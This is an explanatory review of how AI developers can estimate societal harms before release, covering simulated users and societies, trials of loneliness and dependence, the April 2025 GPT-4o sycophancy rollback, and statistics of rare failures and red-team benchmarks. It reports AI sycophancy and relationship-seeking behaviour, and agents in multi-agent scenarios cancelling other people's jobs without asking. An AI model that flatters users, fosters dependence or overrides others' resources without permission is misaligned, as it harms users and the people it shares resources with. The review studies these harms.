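Simulated users seem most useful for broad comparisons between models. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and rated them, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order overall. But they were much worse at predicting an individual's judgements than that person's earlier or repeated choices would have been, and they talked about different topics. This is a serious weakness when estimating harms that depend on how a particular person reacts.

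One such harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

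The simulator's responses depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, real users objected 12% of the time and the simulator 58%, often by correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. If the invented chatbot told a simulated patient that it was safe to stop a necessary drug, the patient might well object and give the chatbot a chance to correct itself. A real patient who wanted to stop would probably accept the answer, so the simulation would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

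The problem varies between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges much as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang used language models to label the messages, and the result for GPT-6 Luna almost disappeared when one of two alternative judges labeled them. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but a developer should still check how a simulator reacts to disagreement before using it to test for sycophancy.

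With persuasion, the error may go the other way. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. It imitated eventual buyers well but made non-buyers too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A safety test that used these simulated customers could overstate how easily an AI system can persuade people.

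When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest, its average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen's conclusion that prompting doesn't solve the problem seems too pessimistic. The simulator couldn't know what each customer would eventually decide, so even an ideal simulator would make some future buyers too reluctant and some future non-buyers too keen. The revised prompt produced much the same pattern. With that prompt, the simulator might be good enough to estimate the average effect of a sales tactic, but not to identify who is vulnerable to it.

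Emotional dependence is probably the hardest harm to simulate. It can build over months and depends on what else is happening in someone's life, such as whether friends call or a relationship ends. A simulated user has no life between conversations unless the tester writes one. The tester would also have to decide how quickly affection for a chatbot turns into reliance on it, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The harms that Cha calls experiential, which people recognise and report because they feel bad, are hard to simulate for a similar reason, since a simulated reaction is only a guess at how a person would feel.

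A simulator could mislead a developer even if it perfectly imitated people in short conversations. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, real participants who had talked to each model for only a few minutes preferred models that had become more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A simulator that accurately reproduced their ratings would have rated the same models higher, regardless of how those models might affect someone who used them every day for a year.

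## Simulated societies and effects on whole populations

Even a perfect simulated user would show only how one person's conversations go. But polarisation, loss of trust in the news and less variety in the stories people write all depend on how people affect one another. To study these effects before release, a developer could simulate a whole population twice, once with the new system and once without it, as a baseline, and compare the results.

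### From written rules to language models

Researchers simulated populations long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, a programmer gives each simulated person, or agent, a few rules to follow, then runs the program to see what pattern forms. In a famous example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households from two groups live on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, the groups can end up living almost entirely apart.

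Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, reduce such models to two lines:

behaviour now = f(population, environment now)

environment next = g(environment now, behaviour now)

In Schelling's model, the environment is the map of who lives where, f is the rule for moving, and g updates the map. Because g updates the map, each agent's choice changes what the others face next.

Programmers who write an agent's rules by hand know exactly why it acts, but the rules are crude. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a resource when the price and its own needs reach set levels. A rule like that would be very hard to write for whether someone shares a sarcastic post about immigration. A language model can make that choice from a description of the person and the post, and can also write a reply,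 but nobody can read the rule it follows.

The first well-known system of this kind, Generative Agents, put 25 characters in a village, where they spread news and organised activities together. The later OASIS can run a million agents. These simulations have grown faster in size than in realism. Of the 11 earlier platforms that Zhang and colleagues list, only four aimed to match real data, and most of the others aimed to show that agents behave in recognisable ways.

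### One run of a simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a deliberately simple social network with 500 agents, all played by GPT-4o-mini. They based each agent on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. A language model expanded the respondent's age, income, party, religion and other details into a biography with a job and hobbies.

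A run has 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per agent. At each step the program picks a random agent, which can write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow another user. The agent's timeline contains ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from strangers. Strangers' posts are more likely to appear if many users have reposted them.

At the end, the researchers examined who followed whom. One of their measures was the E–I index:

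E–I = (follows across political groups − follows within them) / all follows

The average over five runs was −0.84, so only 8% of follows crossed political lines. The top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (r = 0.11), but in one of the five runs this correlation was only 0.01, so a researcher who had run the program once might have missed it.

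People often complain about similar patterns on real platforms, although researchers still dispute how widespread echo chambers are. The resemblance is loose because Larooij and Törnberg aimed to reproduce general patterns rather than match the figures for any actual network.

### What language models can predict about people

The best evidence for using language models as stand-ins for people comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and ask everyone the same questions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans in 70 such experiments. They calculated each message's effect by comparing the simulated groups' answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.85,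 at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

The later version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that correlations between predicted and actual effects remained high for experiments that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, which is evidence that the model was not simply remembering published results. It also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology says the predicted effects were about double the actual ones. Researchers could correct a consistent doubling by halving the predictions, but correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies. Outside surveys, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, with weaker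 results on complex social issues.

A simulated society also needs agents who differ in the ways that people do. To create them, some researchers build digital twins, which are language models given extensive information about one real person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one early set of twins reproduced people's survey answers 86% as accurately as the people did when asked again.

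In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by inviting people who had already answered over 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, then giving the same studies to their digital twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
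|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. Basing them on hundreds of personal answers barely improved accuracy over using facts such as age, sex and party, though it did improve the correlation. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Their group averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, so Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins predicted an average about as well as a survey of ten people would.

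These results are compatible with the high correlation for survey experiments. A model can predict which of two messages will persuade more Americans even if it can't predict which people are easier to persuade. Predicting the more persuasive message may be enough for someone choosing between two public health leaflets, but a simulated society also has to get the differences between individuals right, because it matters who acts first and who follows.

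### From separate answers to a society

In a simulated society, one agent's answer becomes part of what the next agent reads, so a small error can grow. Participants in a survey experiment don't influence each other, because they answer alone and read only what the researcher chose.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show that a small difference in individuals can greatly change what a group does. The same arithmetic applies to a new companion chatbot. Suppose that the first of 100 people will try it regardless, the second will try it once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All 100 end up using it. Now suppose that a simulation gets 99 of these people right but makes the second person wait for two others instead of one. In the simulation, only the first person ever tries the chatbot. The average number of others that people wait for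 rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the simulation would have looked almost perfect in a survey.

Some social processes are less sensitive to the details of individual behavior. In Schelling's model, households separate under a wide range of rules, so a simulation with somewhat inaccurate agents could still get that result right. Researchers need to know which kind of process they are simulating before they rely on the results, but few have checked.

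### How researchers check their simulations

A few months before publishing their own simulation, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on a subjective judgement of whether the agents seemed believable, and 15 had no other check. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability. Believability is a weak test because language models are very good at producing plausible text, even when the person being simulated would not have written it.

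A better check is to compare agents with the people they represent. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had three small models predict how real users had replied to posts and news articles. The models predicted better when given examples of a user's earlier replies than when given a written biography, which is what Larooij and Törnberg gave their agents. Further training on real replies brought the models' English replies closer to the real ones in wording and meaning. In Luxembourgish, it made the replies' length more realistic but moved their meaning further from what people had written.

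The results of a realistic simulation may still depend on details that shouldn't matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to play strategically for the most points over ten rounds. Presenting the same instructions in a different format, such as a table instead of a paragraph, changed how often it cooperated by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change in format shifted another model's cooperation rate by 1 percentage point.

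In their second test, a simulated echo chamber, polarisation depended on how the researchers connected the agents and which ones they placed at the centre. This is less troubling than an effect of prompt format, because these factors probably affect polarisation among real people too. Prompt format has no counterpart in society, so any effect that depends on it is an artefact. Ye and colleagues want researchers to vary such choices and report which results hold, with the strictest checks for simulations meant to guide policy.

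Zhao and colleagues add that reproducing a pattern doesn't explain it. Language models are trained on a lot of text about echo chambers. If simulated partisans follow their own side only because that text describes partisans doing so, they may keep doing it whatever the feed shows them. The simulation would then match behavior under the existing feed but be useless for testing a new one. Zhao and colleagues accept that prediction alone may be enough where researchers can compare it with observed outcomes, but an unreleased AI system has no observed outcomes yet.

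Large simulations can also make results look more certain than they are. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) put eight copies of one model, differing only in their private briefings, through 30 rounds of conversation about how to divide a budget. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the briefings but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each interacting population as a single observation.

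The evidence that conversation itself caused the shift is weaker than the title suggests. Copies that wrote a similar amount alone shifted about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The main measure also records how far agents moved, not whether they moved together. Still, the advice is sound, because agents who have read each other's messages share a history. A standard formula shows how much that can matter:

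effective number of agents = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation between agents)

With a modest correlation of 0.05 between agents, 500 agents provide as much information as 19 independent ones, and a million provide as much as 20. Rerunning the whole simulation therefore provides far more information than adding agents. Larooij and Törnberg calculated their margins of error from whole runs, but they had only five runs for each version of the feed.

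### Changing the feed in a simulation and on Facebook

Researchers can rarely compare a simulated society with a real experiment, but changes to social media feeds allow an approximate comparison. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to their simulated network, including showing strangers' posts in order of time instead of popularity. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave chronological feeds to a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). In a related experiment, researchers cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

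| Change | Simulated network | Real platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Followers spread more evenly, no less political sorting, extreme users gained influence | Less time on the platform, more political and untrustworthy content, no significant change in polarisation |
| More content from the other side | Little effect on any measure | More contact with opposing sources, no measurable change in eight attitudes |

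The results consistently show that neither change cures political division, that showing people more from the other side does little by itself, and that a chronological feed has drawbacks. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a third field experiment that broadly supports these findings. Cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers had registered in advance.

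The details match less well. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more content from moderate friends and less uncivil content, but in the simulation it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. These are different measures, so both findings could be true. The simulation could not have reproduced the large fall in time spent on the real platforms, because its agents never left. Meta had also temporarily changed its ordinary feed around the election in a way that reduced untrustworthy news, so the chronological feed may have looked worse by comparison than it normally would.

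Most importantly, the simulation changed the feed for all 500 agents, while Guess and colleagues changed it for a sample of users and everyone else kept the old one. The simulation's strongest effect was on the whole network, where the most popular user's following fell from 203 to 56 on average. In the experiment, people who write posts to attract attention had little reason to write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment therefore leaves out any effect that feeds have by changing what people post. The simulation measured only follows and reposts, so it could not show a change in political attitudes.

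The field experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the simulation's main result. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper limits on what the changes could achieve, because they made each change more extreme than a company would. This holds only if the agents respond like people. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tend to be stereotyped, and if simulated partisans are too, real users might respond more to posts from the other side than the agents did. A better test would be to publish a forecast before a platform changes its feed for everyone in one country, then compare the result with similar countries.

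### When the population is made of AI agents

Many of these difficulties shrink when the population consists of AI agents, because the simulated agents are the same programs as the deployed ones. A developer who wants to know what happens when thousands of booking assistants compete for the same appointments can run the actual assistants, without having to establish that a model imitates people well.

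In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several people's agents shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a team of one agent per person to a single coordinator serving everyone. Current models could handle each request on its own, so testing one agent at a time would probably have found nothing wrong.

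In the computing scenarios, researchers' agents had to fit jobs of varying importance into an overnight budget too small for all of them. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the value of a perfect plan. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when its members could message each other and 7% when they could not. Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the scenarios also differed between team sizes. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would favor behavior that many users would resent.

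More communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments by moving routine ones, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81.0% without them, when they could still share information through patients' notes. Clearer instructions did help. When Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day visit, use what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call, success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3% without those instructions. The simulation revealed a problem and let the researchers test a remedy before release.

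Agents that run on the same model can also cause problems by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources. A group completed all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose resource A and at least two chose B. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt, either the same for the whole group or different for each member. In one comparison, agents chose A about as often with different numbers (158 of 216 choices) as with the same number (160 of 216), but the choices within groups were more mixed with different numbers, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

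The overall share of requests sent to A does not show whether groups complete their jobs. If two-thirds of groups send all nine agents to A and the rest send all nine to B, no group completes its jobs. If every group sends six agents to A and three to B, every group does. A test that sampled agents one at a time would find the same result in both cases, with two-thirds of requests going to A.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the market for AI models over 40 monthly rounds. Language models played six AI companies, their funders and a regulator, while fixed rules governed 51 groups of customers. Keeping benchmark questions secret narrowed the gap between a product's score and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer these results only as hypotheses, and the language models may not accurately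 imitate the human managers and officials they stood in for. If companies handed such decisions to AI agents, the same kind of simulation could come much closer to a direct test.

Even with the real agents, a tester has to invent the people who instruct them and the other systems they meet. Paliskara and colleagues invented their patients and researchers, who could not complain or take over when an agent stalled. They also reported each team's results for one model at a time, but agents from several companies would probably use a real clinic's calendar, and the developer could not test some of those agents before release.

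## Trials with people and limited releases

A simulated patient reacts only in ways that the tester has allowed for. Real people misunderstand a chatbot, get bored with it or start to rely on it, and researchers can observe this without having to predict it. This is the main attraction of treating a release as a trial that widens in steps:

| Step | Scale | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
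|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Hundreds of people, one sitting | Immediate reactions and misunderstandings | Habits and other effects that build up |
| Randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands of people, several weeks | Average effects, such as a change in loneliness | Rare or slow harms |
| Small release | Perhaps 1% of users | Common faults in ordinary use | Anything the company doesn't measure, and effects of mass use |
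| Wide release | Everyone | Rare harms and effects of mass use | The cause of a change, once there is nobody left to compare |

A trial that lasts one sitting can miss effects that appear over several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people talk to the model once. After four weeks, people with the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points out of 100 higher on wanting AI companionship in future than people with the relationship-avoiding versions. Among people who had only one conversation, there was no significant difference a month later.

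### Trials of loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of this kind, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

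On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

Differences between the groups were small. People given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those free to choose their topics (a coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users in an analysis that adjusted for time spent chatting. However, the voices led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 for text), so the adjustment may have removed part of the voices' effect.

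The heaviest users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were already lonely may have chatted more.

Later trials included comparison groups that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion bot or playing word games. The researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion bot.

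*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 first-year students used a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood but did no more for loneliness than the journal. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a more favourable result, based largely on asking people how lonely they felt just before and just after a chat. Both findings could be true, since a conversation can bring relief that doesn't last.

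These trials could easily have missed a small effect. The word-game trial had 183 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. Giving up AI seems to have an effect only about a quarter of that size.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after that group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their working hours did not change significantly. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so few of them can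 have been using it as a substitute for friends. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead.

The evidence is good but not conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in and more of the two-week group completed the final survey (86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group). An analysis that adjusted for dropouts gave similar results. Emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

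A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how it compares with other versions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They spent just as much time with other people, so a company that tracked only that time would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

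The trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues comes closer to the kind of figure a risk estimate needs. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, with no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. About one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among a million users, that would be about 43,000 extra people. The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency, but it isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of those people would be harmed.

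Evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI to lower well-being about a year later, but the study did not randomly assign use, and only 439 of 1,182 users answered the second survey. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, concludes that dependence and the displacement of human contact are documented in some groups, but that nobody has yet measured these as causal effects across a whole population.

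### Three kinds of test on the same product

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining field tests with model tests and red teaming. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for risky ones. In one, red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The other tasks were planning meals around dietary needs and planning a trip.

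Assessors labelled 508 conversations, and human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk, and published three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

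NIST warns against comparing the applications, but the scores within each row can be compared. Each kind of test gave a different application its worst score. A developer who used only fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner had almost no faults.

Ordinary users and assessors also disagreed about risk. In the field test of the television guide, users' answers implied more risk than the assessors' labels (5.00 compared with 3.58), but for the other two applications they implied less. People may not notice that a confident travel tip is wrong, so asking whether they are satisfied can't replace checking the AI's answers.

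The pilot doesn't show which kind of test best predicts harm. It used only three to eight fixed prompts per task, and its questionnaires covered how likely people were to cook a recommended meal, but not what happened if they did. In 111 of 741 judgements, the assessor labelling the conversation couldn't decide whether the application had broken its rules. NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026.

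### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o with automated tests, expert testers and a small group of users, but still had to withdraw it within days of releasing it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined model generally did well in automated tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test to compare users' reactions to the old and new models, and the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it.

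OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

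None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test recorded ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. The training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test partly measured how well the training had worked. A larger test would have had the same problem, because adding more people who enjoy flattery would not remove the bias from these measures.

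Later experiments suggest this was predictable. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said it understood them best. In the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A short comparison therefore tests such a model when it is most appealing. OpenAI admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

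The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the figures over the testers. That is a fair criticism, but a company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. The testers' unease could instead have prompted one more test. Flattery is visible in transcripts, so grading a few hundred replies for it would probably have shown before release whether the testers were right.

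OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would test the model before release.

OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed the update, which people who favour releasing systems in steps can cite as support. But the small release had been falsely reassuring, and the company then completed the rollout in about a day, leaving almost no time to learn from the first people who received the update.

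### Harms that a trial of individuals misses

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 2,000. The chance that a trial of 1,000 people includes no case at all is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

So the researchers have about a 61% chance of seeing no cases of harm in the trial, even though the same chatbot would harm 250,000 of 500 million users. They would need about 6,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

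One case is also weak evidence if the same harm happens to people who don't use the chatbot. If one person in 2,000 would come to harm anyway and the chatbot doubles that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the trials above were far smaller. A release to 1% of 500 million users would be large enough, but the company would also have to find out who had come to harm, and much of the harm happens away from the chatbot.

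A larger trial doesn't help measure effects that pass from one person to another. When people in the trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues stopped asking ChatGPT for help, some asked friends and colleagues instead. Presumably, those friends and colleagues receive fewer such requests when AI is available. The researchers at UBC suggest that giving support, as well as receiving it, makes people feel that they matter. If so, someone who doesn't use a chatbot could become lonelier because their friends use one.

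Here is an invented example. A chatbot adds 1 point to the loneliness score of anyone in an office who uses it. It also adds up to 1 point to everybody's score, in proportion to the share of colleagues who use it. Researchers give the chatbot to a random half of the staff:

- Users become 1.5 points lonelier, 1 from their own use and 0.5 from their colleagues' use.
- Non-users become 0.5 points lonelier.
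- The trial reports the difference, 1 point.

If everyone in the office used the chatbot, each person would be 2 points lonelier. The trial measures only half of that harm because its comparison group has been harmed too.

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning whole offices or schools to have the system or go without it. But people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so the formula for the effective number of simulated agents applies within each school too. With a correlation of 0.05 between pupils at the same school, 1,000 pupils in 20 schools of 50 provide about as much information as 290 pupils assigned individually.

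Even a trial in a whole school is too small to show some effects. The 2020 feed experiments, for example, couldn't show how Facebook would change if everyone's feed changed. A company could release an AI system in some countries before others, but countries differ in many ways, and a few of them make a poor comparison group. Asking people to give up AI doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who stops using ChatGPT for two weeks still lives among people who use it, so researchers would learn little about what society would be like without it.

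### Consent

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, an ethics board approved the plan, and participants gave explicit, informed consent and received $100 each, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Companies that test a new version on some of their users typically rely on their terms of service instead. An opt-in phase like the one OpenAI proposed comes closer to real consent, because people at least know they are testing something.

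Asking for consent can also make the results less representative. Zhao, Wang and colleagues could study only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who would refuse are probably the most attached to it, and giving it up may affect them most. Volunteers for an early release are likely to be enthusiasts, who may forgive faults that would upset other people.

Telling participants everything can spoil a trial too. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell people which version of the chatbot they had, since people who know that a chatbot is flattering them would probably react differently. A company could reasonably compromise by telling participants in advance that the model may behave differently, what the company will measure and how to leave, then explaining the details afterwards. It should also check on participants during the trial, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did.

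None of this covers friends and colleagues who are affected without using the system. Cha warns that relying on users to report harm to a personalised system may also require people in marginalised groups to do more of the work and give up more of their privacy.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on the company's servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept using their copies of the sycophantic version. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can still run a trial and a small release on its own servers first.

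Testing the original model may not be enough, because people can modify a published model. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made Llama seek relationships by directly adjusting its internal activity, which required an open model. Somebody building a companion app could do the same without an ethics board or any monitoring of users. In the trial, people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version and less attached to the most extreme one. A developer who tested only the original and the most extreme version could therefore miss the version most likely to make people dependent.

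## Rare harms and adversarial testing

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know that the worst failures will almost never happen. The usual evidence is a clean result: testers tried many prompts and saw no failures. If a model fails at a rate p, then:

chance of no failures in n independent tests = (1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in n tests more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths from endoscopic operations. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety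 signals*.

Suppose a chatbot gives a catastrophic reply once in every 10 million replies. At a billion replies a day, the failure would happen about 100 times a day. It would take about 30 million tests without a failure to rule out that rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure this rare. The chance of seeing even one case is about 10%.

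Clean results are much better evidence about common failures. Kaur calculated how often a model would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

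AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. A run with no failures on AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts would have such a run about 95% of the time, and a model ten times safer would have one 99.5% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes them.

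The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 50.

Passing a test also provides no evidence about the kinds of conversation that the test leaves out. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

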